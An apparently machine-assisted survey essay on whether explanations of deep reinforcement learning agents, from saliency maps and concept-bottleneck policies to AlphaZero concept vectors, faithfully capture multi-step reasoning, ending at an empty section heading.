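# Can explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents capture multi-step reasoning faithfully?

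## What a faithful explanation of a decision over time must show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards and penalties how to act over a series of steps. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Such systems play chess and Go better than any person, and engineers train robots and self-driving cars with related methods. A trained network stores what it has learned in a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody can read the reason for an action directly from them. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to recover these reasons in terms a person can follow.

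The difficulty specific to explaining reinforcement learning agents is that their decisions play out over time. An image classifier maps one picture to one label, whereas a chess program may give up a pawn for an attack that arrives ten moves later. Many explanation methods look at a single moment, either by colouring the parts of the screen that affected a choice or by listing the features present when the agent made it. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, observes that such heat maps, along with selected clips of play and sets of rules, often miss the temporal dependencies and long-horizon reasoning in sequential decisions.

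### Rewards, values and search

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic set-up as a loop between an agent, which is the trained system that acts, and its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, updates its internal state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and perhaps a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. A state is the situation at one moment, such as a chess position. A rollout is a sequence of states and actions, either real or simulated.

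Training aims at more than the next reward. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the discounted return from that step is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

and so on to the end of the episode. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters. At γ = 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so training slightly favours the quicker route. As a rough guide, γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to a horizon of about T steps, which gives 100 steps at 0.99 and 20 at 0.95.

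The value function is the expected return. For a state s, it is V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], assuming the agent follows its policy from then on. For a state s and a first action a, it is the Q-value, Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]. An agent with accurate Q-values can act well just by taking the action with the highest Q-value.

Murphy traces a simple learning rule, Q-learning, through a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at one end and γ = 0.9. After the first episode, the cell next to the reward has a Q-value of 1 for moving towards it. After the second, the middle cell has 0.9, and after the third, the far cell has 0.81. The agent in the far cell then heads for the reward because 0.81 is greater than 0. It doesn't compute future steps at that moment, since training has already included the future reward in the Q-value. Saying that the agent moved because it foresaw the reward would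 therefore misdescribe how it chose the move, even though it would fairly describe what the move is good for.

Other agents do compute possible futures when choosing an action, which researchers call look-ahead. The usual method in board games is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one branch at a time. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides each round into four steps. In selection, the program follows moves through the existing tree until it reaches a position with an untried move. Expansion adds that move to the tree. Simulation plays on from there, with a fast and often random policy, until the game ends. Backup uses the result to update the statistics of the positions along the path. A common selection rule picks the move with the highest w/n + c√(ln N / n), where w is the number of wins recorded for the move, n the number of times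 the search has tried it, N the number of visits to the position before it, and c a constant. The first term is higher for moves with a better win rate, and the second for moves tried less often. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most.

AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, replaces random playouts with value estimates from its neural network. Its search tree records which lines the search examined and which it dropped. Most agents record far less, but the tree doesn't show why the network rated one position above another.

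### Static and dynamic concepts

In this literature, a concept is a property that a person can understand and that researchers use to describe what an agent represents or responds to. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes static concepts, which an observer can find in a single state, from dynamic concepts, which require a sequence of states. For example, a car's being on the highway is a static concept, while its acceleration is a dynamic one. To find dynamic concepts in AlphaZero, the researchers set up an optimisation problem that compares lines of play. A plan, meaning a sequence of possible future actions that the agent represents, is a dynamic concept because no single position shows that the agent is carrying one out.

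The border is less firm than the definitions suggest. If the state includes an accelerometer reading, "accelerating" becomes static, and Murphy notes that one can always enlarge the state until it contains the whole past. The future is harder to absorb. "The door is reachable with this key" is true or false of a single state, but checking it requires working through what would happen next. An agent may also hold a plan that covers many time steps in its activations (the numbers its network produces while it processes an input) at one identifiable time step.

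Decisions over time depend on things outside the present state in several ways, and it helps to separate temporal dependencies from strategic ones. The simplest temporal dependency is memory. Murphy gives the example of an agent that sees a door. The same image may correspond to many places in a building, each of which calls for a different action, so the right choice depends on what the agent saw earlier. Consequences can also be delayed, with the present action affecting a reward many steps later. When an agent commits to a plan, its action depends on its own earlier choice. For example, if two exits are equally good, it keeps walking to the one it first set out for.

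Strategic dependencies link an action to a later goal or to something that could have happened instead. Fetching a key is a subgoal, valuable only because the key opens a door. A detour may make sense only when compared with the shorter path that the agent rejected, and a quiet chess move only in light of the reply that it prevents. A complete recording of an episode contains the earlier observation and the later reward, so a researcher can at least look for a temporal link between them. But the recording omits the rejected path and the prevented reply, which a researcher can find only in a search tree, in the network's activations, or by running an experiment.

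### The key and the door

Suppose two agents live in the same set of rooms, each of which has a key and a locked door. The door agent was trained with a reward of 1 for opening doors, and the key agent with a reward of 1 for picking up keys. Both walk to the key whenever they see it. A researcher who extracts static concepts finds the same rule in both agents, "key visible, so walk to key", and it matches every action that either agent takes on the way there. The rule describes their behaviour in these rooms accurately, but as an explanation it misses the only difference between them, which is what each was rewarded for.

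Suppose γ is 0.99, the key is 5 steps away, and the agent can open the door in 15 steps. Walking to the key is then worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to the door agent and 0.99⁵ = 0.95 to the key agent. Removing the door lowers the correct value to 0 for the door agent but leaves it at 0.95 for the key agent. If both agents have learned their values well, the door agent now ignores the key and the key agent still walks to it.

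Removing the door does not fully settle whether an agent was planning to open it, for two reasons. First, if every training room had a door, the door agent never had to check for one. It may have learned a habit of walking to keys, much as the agent in the three-cell corridor follows a stored number, and it would then walk to the key in the doorless room too. In that case, the key agent's description would be the right one for its present decision, whatever the designers rewarded. Second, an agent that stops walking to the key when the door disappears may have been planning to open the door, or it may follow the slightly longer static rule "key visible and door visible". To separate these possibilities, the experimenter can leave both in view and wall off the door so that no path leads to it. An agent following the static rule would still walk to the key, while an agent that had computed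 a plan through the door should do something else, because that plan no longer works.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) apply the same logic to driving systems that write out their reasons. If a car changes lanes because of a fallen tree, it should drive straight on once the tree is gone.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The key-and-door case depends on a distinction that language-processing researchers drew for their own systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. An explanation can have one property entirely without the other. In their worst case, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that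 is unrelated to how the program made the forecast.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people perform better with explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and their results improve, even though the highlights do not reflect the model's reasoning. Admoni reports a related tension in reinforcement learning. Users strongly preferred written summaries of an agent's policy to demonstrations of play, but such summaries become harder to check against the agent's behavior as they become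 more abstract and fluent.

Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing evaluations rest on a few unstated assumptions, one of which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The key and door agents make the same decisions in every room anyone has tried, yet they reason differently. The assumption holds only if "the same decisions" includes decisions in rooms that nobody has built yet. Fidelity has the same problem. It is the accuracy with which a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate or describe the agent, reproduces the agent's decisions. The surrogate "Key visible, so walk to key" has perfect fidelity for both agents as long as the room has a door.

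Another assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. This is the basis for erasure tests, in which the researcher deletes the parts that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumption, and it looks especially weak for decisions over time, because the importance of one part can depend on another, as when a key matters only if there is a door.

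They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. A critic can always find such an input, so research that only collects counterexamples will eventually rule out every method. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and regions of the input, and whether that is enough for the intended use. They leave the formal measure to others. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any other, which applies to agents that designers build out of readable parts.

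### Reading and changing activations

Most of the stronger evidence about agents comes from work on the network's activations, and a handful of techniques recur.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many states, label each state by whether the concept holds, train the classifier on some of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest. The probe is often linear, which means it looks for one direction in activation space along which the concept increases. Using probes of this general kind, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the trained network, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe may also have computed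 the concept itself from information that a plain copy of the board would contain.

Patching tests whether an agent uses the information at a given place in its network to make a decision. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a room with a door and the same room without it, and copies the activations at that place from the first run into the second. If the agent now heads for the key in the doorless room, the copied activations carry information about the door that the decision depends on.

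In ablation, the researcher removes some of the network's activations by setting them to zero, or to their average over many states, and sees what the agent can no longer do. The results need careful interpretation, because an unusual pattern of zeros can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the concept being studied.

In steering, researchers push a network's activations along a direction, usually found with a probe or a similar method, that is thought to represent a concept, and check whether behaviour changes as expected. Schut and colleagues validate their concept vectors by amplifying each one inside AlphaZero and checking whether its moves fit the concept better. A change in behaviour after patching, ablation or steering means little without a comparison, because almost any large enough disturbance changes what a network does.

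### Four tests

Put together, these considerations yield four things to ask of any explanation of a decision over time.

1. Decoding. A probe can read the information that the explanation names from the agent's activations, and can do so better than the same kind of probe can from the raw input. "Key visible" fails to impress here, because the key is on the screen. "Will open the door within twenty steps" is more interesting, provided the activations beat the picture of the room.

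2. Intervention. Changing the named representation changes behaviour in the direction that the explanation predicts, and more than a random change of the same size does. Erasing the door from the door agent's activations should stop it from fetching the key while leaving it able to walk round obstacles.

3. Prediction. The explanation forecasts what the agent will do in situations that played no part in producing it, including those where the agent fails. If the door agent plans with a false belief about which key fits which lock, a good explanation predicts the wrong key.

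4. Coverage. The researchers state in what share of the agent's decisions the explanation holds, and where it stops holding.

The tests check different things. Decoding information from a network does not show that the network uses it, which is why intervention is also needed. An intervention may work on twenty hand-picked positions and few others, and only a coverage figure would reveal this. A surrogate can predict an agent's decisions correctly while computing them differently, as the static rule does for both agents in rooms with doors. The prediction test should include failures because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue in another setting, an evaluation that relies on correct answers measures what people think the model should do. An account such as "it plays this move because the move is best" fits every good decision of a strong agent without explaining any of them. The coverage test follows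 from their view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. A method that is faithful for a third of an agent's decisions can be useful to someone who knows which third.

### The precedent of saliency maps

Some published explanations of game-playing agents would have met none of these demands. For several years the standard tool was the saliency map, a heat map laid over the game screen that marks the regions with the most influence on the agent's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 46 claims based on these maps, drawn from 11 papers in a pool of 90. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation for its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence, and one of those relied on more saliency maps from repeated runs. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had noticed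 a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

The best-known claim concerned a plan in the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A skilled player drills a tunnel so that the ball gets behind the wall and destroys bricks from above. Trained agents also make these tunnels, and the saliency map highlights the area around them, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim there. Atrey and colleagues restated this as a testable hypothesis that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that this leads it to steer the ball towards the tunnel. They then moved the tunnel sideways by editing the game's state in a reimplementation of Atari games, because blurring or masking pixels produces screens that the game could never generate. If the agent represented tunnels as such, the salient region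 should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the saliency pattern faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when it moved right, and shifting the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

Two experiments on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, also counted against the saliency maps. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, so the researchers changed the score in four ways, including freezing it and replacing it with random numbers. Each change altered the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency on the score stayed close to its original pattern over time. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was statistically significant in only one case. In the second experiment, an enemy's saliency had almost no relation to its distance from the player over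 1,000 recorded frames, although enemies had seemed to become more salient as they approached. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also made little difference to their saliency.

The experiments cover two games and one type of agent, a network without memory. They also measure saliency more than behaviour. The Breakout result therefore shows that the agent's plan can't be inferred from the heat map, but it doesn't establish whether the agent aims at tunnels. Testing that would require moving the tunnel and recording where the ball goes.

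## Policies that choose each action from concepts of the current state

Researchers draw a saliency map after an agent has finished training, so nothing forces the map to match how the agent chooses. Another approach is to build the agent to choose every action from named concepts. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) describes the usual form, a concept-based policy with two stages. The first stage, the concept predictor, maps a state s to a list g(s) = [c₁(s), …, cₖ(s)], where each value is 1 if the concept holds and 0 if it doesn't. The second stage chooses an action using only this list, so it treats any two states with the same list alike.

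The design comes from image classification, where researchers call it a concept bottleneck model. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the standard argument that the concepts should explain the output well because all information from input to output passes through them. For agents, the corresponding claim is that such policies are faithful by construction.

### Training and correcting the two stages

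Raman and colleagues first train an image network to predict the concepts from 50,000 steps of play, then use rewards to train the second stage to act on those predictions. The image network needs examples labelled with the correct concept values. In a simple game, a program can compute these values from the positions of the objects, but elsewhere a person may have to supply them. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods needed people to label concepts continuously while the agent trained, and they aim to reduce that labour.

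A concept-based policy can also learn by distillation, in which a student model copies the actions of a trained, opaque teacher. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) uses this method. In ordinary distillation, the student copies the teacher's choice in each state, so if the teacher searched ahead to find a move, the student can learn the move without learning to search.

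The bottleneck also lets a person correct the agent. If the predictor misses a key on the screen, the person changes "key visible" from 0 to 1 and the second stage recomputes the action. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses a similar procedure for classifiers, setting one concept at a time to its true value and recomputing the probability of the label. With an agent, the correction lasts for one step, so the person has to repeat it if the predictor makes the same mistake in the next state.

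Raman and colleagues also cite *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) as earlier work on concept policies. According to its subtitle, it aims to benefit the agent's learning and the user's understanding. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, neither benefit would show that the explanations are faithful.

### Choosing concepts by their effect on decisions

Someone has to choose which concepts go into the list. Raman and colleagues start with 12 candidate concepts for CartPole (a pole-balancing task), 44 for MiniGrid (a grid world with a key and a locked door), and 228 for Pong. They treat a choice of concepts as a state abstraction, a rule that groups states and treats each group as a single state. A concept is decision-relevant if dropping it would merge states that require different actions.

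Their example has four cells in a loop. Cells 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 at every step, and cells 2 and 4 give none. With the single concept "even number", the agent can stay on odd cells and move on from even ones, for an average return of 9.5. The concept "divisible by 3" groups cell 1 with cells 2 and 4, so the agent leaves cell 1 despite its reward, and the average return drops to 9.1.

For larger problems they measure how much it matters to confuse two states. The Q-distance between s and s′ is

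D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|,

the largest gap in value for any one action. The abstraction error ε is the largest Q-distance between two states in the same group. Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), chooses at most k concepts so as to minimise the total Q-distance between the pairs of states that the concepts fail to separate. It also requires the concepts to separate a set share, ρ, of the pairs with different best actions. The states come from recorded play by a policy trained without concepts, and a separate network estimates the Q-values.

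The method guarantees that if the concepts have abstraction error ε, the best policy that uses only those concepts loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value compared with the best policy overall. This bound is weak when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, it is 20,000ε. If each reward is between 0 and 1, no discounted return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the (1 − γ)² term is hard to improve on and is standard in this theory.

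A second theorem states that DRS finds the concepts with the smallest possible ε, but it doesn't cover the version of DRS used in the experiments. The theorem assumes ρ = 0, and its proof relies on a constraint that makes the algorithm separate the most distant pairs first. In the experiments, Raman and colleagues set ρ to 0.75 and dropped the constraint, which they found too strict. Restoring it lowered the reward in CartPole.

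When the predictors were perfect and each method could use a quarter of the candidate concepts, DRS beat the best alternative in four of the five environments: by 159% in CartPole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in the boxing game. It did poorly in Pong, but recovered there when the predictors made errors. The alternatives were simple methods that chose concepts at random, ranked them by how much each one varies, or ranked them greedily by how well each one accounts for the Q-values. Choosing concepts well doesn't make up for inaccurate predictors. On a scale from 0 to 100, CartPole policies reached 77 with three concepts and predictors that were 95% accurate, but no more than 43 when accuracy was 85%.

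To test correction, Raman and colleagues mostly used deliberately undertrained agents and set a random half of the chosen concepts to their true values. DRS agents then earned 87% more reward than the best alternative in MiniGrid and 40% more in CartPole, but only 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in Boxing. They already had part of this lead before any correction. In CartPole, correcting half the concepts raised the DRS agent's reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%.

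None of these concepts describes future steps, as a plan would. Some include information from the recent past. In Pong and boxing, the researchers compute velocities from the last two frames, and the insulin task includes recent doses and the short-term trend in blood glucose. In MiniGrid, the 11 concepts that DRS typically picks describe the agent's position and direction, nearby obstacles, the rows of the key and door, and whether the door is open. Raman and colleagues observe that the door's location is useful only if the agent can first get the key. That dependency influences the Q-values, and therefore the choice of concepts, but it isn't in the list that a person reads at each step.

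### One action for several reasons

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a key and the right path to an exit, and the agent can't turn back. Opening something with the key pays 1, and the exit pays 0.5 after 10 steps. With γ = 0.99, four versions of the room have these Q-values:

| Room | What the key opens | Q(left) | Q(right) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a door, 15 steps away | 0.86 | 0.45 | left |
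| B | a door, 40 steps away | 0.67 | 0.45 | left |
| C | a chest, 15 steps away | 0.86 | 0.45 | left |
| D | nothing | 0 | 0.45 | right |

If the door or chest is always in view, the agent needs only the static concept "keyhole in view". It goes left when it sees a keyhole and right when it doesn't, and it never makes a mistake.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes abstractions that preserve the best action from those that preserve action values. The first kind merges two states only if the same action is best in both, as "keyhole in view" does. The second merges them only if each action has the same Q-value in both, so it has to keep room B separate from A and C. Raman and colleagues use both conditions. They treat the first as helpful for learning a policy and say that a performance guarantee requires the second. In the four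 rooms, "keyhole in view" has an abstraction error of 0.19, so their formula allows a loss of up to 3,800, but the actual loss is zero.

A concept set can preserve the action values without preserving the reasons behind them. Rooms A and C have identical Q-values, so even a concept set with ε = 0 may merge them, although going left is rewarded because of a door in one room and a chest in the other. Splitting the value by time step would distinguish A from B but not from C, because the rewards in A and C both arrive at step 15. A low abstraction error is therefore evidence that the concepts support good decisions, which is all Raman and colleagues claim, but not that they capture why those decisions are good.

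The concept explanation may still be faithful. If the second stage really follows the rule "keyhole in view, so go left", the door and the chest play no further part in the decision, so "It went left to open the door" would be unfaithful. The rule correctly predicts that the agent will still go left when someone walls off the door but leaves the keyhole in view. The long-run reason explains why training produced the rule, much as it did for the agent in the three-cell corridor.

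Distillation is different because the student may not reason as its teacher does. Suppose the teacher traced a path through the door before choosing left, and the student learned the keyhole rule from it. The rule is then faithful to the student but not to the teacher. If a company deploys the student, the rule is the right thing to inspect. If it deploys the teacher and uses the student to explain it, the student is only a surrogate model, and the teacher may stop going left once someone walls off the door.

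### How much passes through the concepts

In a two-stage policy, any concept that the second stage uses will change some actions when a researcher changes it, so the intervention test is easier to pass than it seems. *Prism* (2026) reports this kind of experiment on an agent that plays Go by assigning each position to a numbered concept. The agent won all its games against the program GnuGo. It won only 51.8% when the researchers replaced its moves under concept C16, which was active in 15.4% of positions, with random legal moves. Those positions are evidently important, but random moves in any important set of positions would lose games, so the result does not show what C16 means.

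The second stage may also be hard to interpret. For Pong, Raman and colleagues feed the chosen concepts into a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each. When a quarter of the candidates are chosen, the network receives 57 concepts. The design guarantees which inputs the decision depended on, but a person who knows all 57 values still doesn't know how the network combined them.

Even the guarantee about inputs depends on what the concept values contain. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that a component can predict a concept and also encode other information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the predictor outputs 0.9 for "key visible" when the door is on the left and 0.7 when it is on the right. Both round to "yes", so a person reads the same concept, but the second stage can use the difference between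 0.9 and 0.7 to locate the door.

Raman and colleagues leave such a channel open. Their theory treats concepts as yes-or-no values, but their trained agents pass on the predictor's unrounded scores to preserve information. This doesn't prove that the agents use the channel. They train the predictor before the second stage, so optimizing for reward never trains it to encode hidden information in the scores. But the second stage can still use any information the scores happen to contain.

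Leakage can also make an agent act worse after a correction. If a person changes a score from 0.7 to exactly 1, the concept is now right, but the agent loses the hint about the door. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents leakage through fractional values but discards some information. Almudévar and colleagues instead add a training term that penalises information in each component that is unrelated to its concept.

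*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), which studies image classifiers, tests for this problem from outside the model by giving it both right and wrong concept values and measuring how far its accuracy rises or falls. If the model gets its information by a route other than the concepts, its accuracy should change less in both cases. Raman and colleagues do only the first half of this test, replacing wrong concept values with right ones. The second half would be to tell the MiniGrid agent that an open door is closed and see whether it goes back to unlock it.

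### Relations that the agent learns for itself

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) uses relations between objects as concepts and learns what the relations mean. Its agents play Atari games by readable rules, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". A language model writes the rules, along with a short program for the ordinary meaning of each relation, such as "left of". For each relation, a small network takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Training aims to increase the agent's reward and penalizes each network for differing from the language model's program.

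In the platform game Kangaroo with the enemies removed, an agent controlled only by the rules scored 3,625 with this method, nearly as high as the 3,683 it scored with relations that experts had written by hand. It scored 1,280 when it learned the relations from reward alone, and 910 when it used the language model's definitions unchanged.

The agent also did better as its relations moved away from the language model's definitions, which makes the rules harder to take literally. In Skiing, "left of the flag" came to cover an area beside and somewhat above the flag, because a skier going downhill has to start steering before reaching the gate. The relation still depends on a single state, but it now includes some anticipation that isn't reflected in its name. Shindo and colleagues found this by mapping where the relation was active, and someone reading only the rules would miss it. In Kangaroo,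 some relations were wrong. "Left of the ladder" was sometimes active for a ladder on another platform, even in agents with reasonable scores.

In the full games, with enemies present, the rules no longer have sole control. The probability of each action is

π = β · π_neural(pixels) + (1 − β) · π_rules(objects),

where β, between 0 and 1, varies with the situation. In Kangaroo, an enemy monkey or a thrown coconut nearby shifts control towards the neural network, which works directly from the pixels. The rules therefore explain a share of each decision, and the average β would be the natural figure to report for coverage. Skiing is an exception, since there the rules always decide.

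The full version of Kangaroo also shows that readable rules can easily suggest the wrong goal. Rules about ladders make it seem that the agent is climbing to the game's goal at the top. But the agent with the highest return, 8,155, reached that goal 0.79 times per episode, while the agent with hand-written relations reached it 3.48 times. An agent can collect points along the way without finishing the climb, and the same rule for the next move is consistent with collecting points or reaching the top.

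### Naming neurons in an ordinary network

Researchers can also look for concepts in a network that already works, instead of building a bottleneck. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) matches single neurons to logical combinations of simple concepts. The method records when a neuron is active over 10,000 states and searches for the combination that overlaps with it most. Overlap is the number of states in which the neuron is active and the combination holds, divided by the number in which at least one is true.

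In a network that plays Blackjack, neuron 28 matches "the player's cards total 17 to 21" with a score of 0.92, and its outgoing weights favour sticking over taking another card. Other matches are looser, such as the concept for neuron 60, which concerns hands of 20 or 21 and scores 0.60. These scores at least measure how well a name fits the neuron it labels, whereas the decimal values in a bottleneck can hide a poor fit.

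Jiang and colleagues validate the names they give neurons by changing the state and checking how each neuron responds. When they lower the player's total from 20 to 14 against a dealer's 9, neuron 28 switches off and the network takes a card instead of sticking. But a competent player would take a card on 14, so the action would probably have changed regardless of neuron 28. Switching off the neuron while leaving the hand at 20 would be a better test of its role. Jiang and colleagues also describe neurons as combining "temporal concepts", but they define every concept as a function of a single state. A neuron that tracked a plan would therefore be named after whatever visible feature correlated with the plan.

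### Adding history and relations

Defenders of concept-based policies can reply that the concepts need not be simple features of the present. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) introduces agents whose concepts include relations between objects. Shindo and colleagues cite it for the finding that agents that play Pong often follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, which is easy to express with such concepts. Concepts could also describe the past, such as "has already picked up the key" or "gave insulin within the last hour".

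The reply is sound in principle, but it makes the list of concepts longer. With 10 objects, a single relation such as "left of" needs a value for each of 90 ordered pairs. Keeping the 11 MiniGrid concepts for each of the last 20 steps gives 220 values, more than most people could read at every move. Selecting concepts also becomes harder. In 200,000 steps of Pong, Raman and colleagues found 1,951 distinct combinations of concept values, and the size of the problem that DRS solves grows with the square of that number. They could solve it in under 10 minutes, but including history would add combinations, because states with the same current values but different pasts would count separately.

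Concepts that span several steps are also harder to label. A person can judge "key visible" from one picture, but needs a clip to judge "on the way to the key", and may not be able to tell even then. Whether the agent "will open the door within 20 steps" depends on what it does next, so labels from early in training go out of date as the agent learns.

A concept such as "the door is reachable with this key" avoids that difficulty because it describes the room, not the agent's later choices. It would also supply the reason that "keyhole in view" leaves out. But in a two-stage policy, the concept predictor, an ordinary neural network, has to compute this concept. A person reading "door reachable, so walk to the key" could not see how the network determined that the door was reachable, or whether it had only learned that doors in its training rooms usually were.

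## AlphaZero: concepts drawn from lines of play

A concept-based policy works from a list that describes the present state, so it doesn't record the alternatives it rejected. AlphaZero's search tree, however, contains both the line it chose and lines it rejected. Schut and colleagues look for dynamic concepts in the differences between the chosen and rejected lines, while earlier studies of AlphaZero looked for concepts in single positions.

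### Probing one position at a time

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues investigated when and where human chess concepts appear in the network. They trained regressions to predict concepts such as material advantage and king safety from the activations of versions of the network saved during and after training. Many concepts became predictable around the time the program's knowledge of openings was developing fastest, which McGrath and colleagues take as a sign of a critical period of rapid learning. They also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using human labels, and could interpret several of them.

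In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, and tested separately what the network represents and what the agent uses. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of six-sided cells (9 by 9 in the study), and each tries to connect two opposite edges. Beginners soon learn the bridge, which is two stones that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other, so the opponent can't separate the stones.

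A probe can check whether the activations contain information about bridges. A behavioural test can present a board where the opponent has just filled one of the two cells, and check whether the agent fills the other. If an agent passes the probe test but fails the behavioural one, it represents bridges but doesn't use them when it needs to. An agent that passes only the behavioural test may have found the reply by searching, even though its network doesn't represent bridges. Lovering and colleagues saw this second kind of gap during training, when the agent discovered concepts through search before its network learned to encode them.

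An agent that passes both tests may still produce the reply without using the representation the probe found. A bridge matters because of a future reply, but an observer can find it on a single board. The chess study has the same limit. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the 2023 preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues observe that the chess study covered known human concepts in the network and did not consider search, move sequences or new concepts. (McGrath is an author of both studies.) A probe for king safety assigns one number to the position after a quiet bishop move, so it can't show that AlphaZero preferred this move because of how exposed the enemy king would be five moves later.

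Familiar labels may also fit worst in the layers closest to the final choice of move. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) analysed a different chess network, a grandmaster-level model with 270 million parameters. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers.

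### How a line of play becomes a vector

Schut and colleagues therefore start without labels. They assume that a plan is meant to increase or avoid something, and they look for a direction in the network's activations that represents it.

In one of the researchers' positions, most players would press an attack on Black's weakened king with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to begin regrouping on the other side of the board, which the researchers describe as the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Both moves begin lines of play that a search can follow. The method takes the line that AlphaZero rates best in its search tree, called the chosen rollout, to a depth of 5 or 10. It also takes an inferior rollout from the same tree, which the search visited less often or valued lower. The researchers discard pairs with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero's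 choice between the two lines may have been arbitrary.

They then run the network on the positions along both lines and record the activations at one layer. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t steps along the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ those t steps along the inferior one. A vector v gives each position a score, v · z, which is a weighted sum of its activations. The method solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T,

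where T is the depth and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Minimising this sum sets most entries to zero, so the vector depends on few neurons. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they use sparsity to express the idea that a unit should contain nothing irrelevant. If a concept matters only to the side whose plan it is, they apply the inequality to every second position.

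Because the inequality applies at every depth, it excludes any quantity that gets worse before it gets better. If the key lies in the opposite direction from the door, the door agent from earlier chooses a line that first leads away from the door. "Closeness to the door" then scores lower than it does along a line that goes straight to the locked door, so the vector for that concept fails to satisfy the inequality, even though the purpose of the plan is to reach the door. "Closeness to the key" does better on the way to the key but may fail on the way back.

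Some plans are meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these plans, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality, requiring the concept's score to be lower along the chosen line. The reversal adds no new information by itself, because if v satisfies the first set of inequalities, −v satisfies the second and has the same norm. The optimisation therefore can't distinguish a plan that improves White's position from one that stops it getting worse, and a person has to decide which description fits.

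A single pair of lines leaves a lot undetermined, so the method also compares the chosen line with inferior lines that branch off later, after one step, two steps and so on. Each comparison adds inequalities. The last branch comes five steps before the end of the chosen line, so that every inferior line is long enough to compare.

### A missing condition

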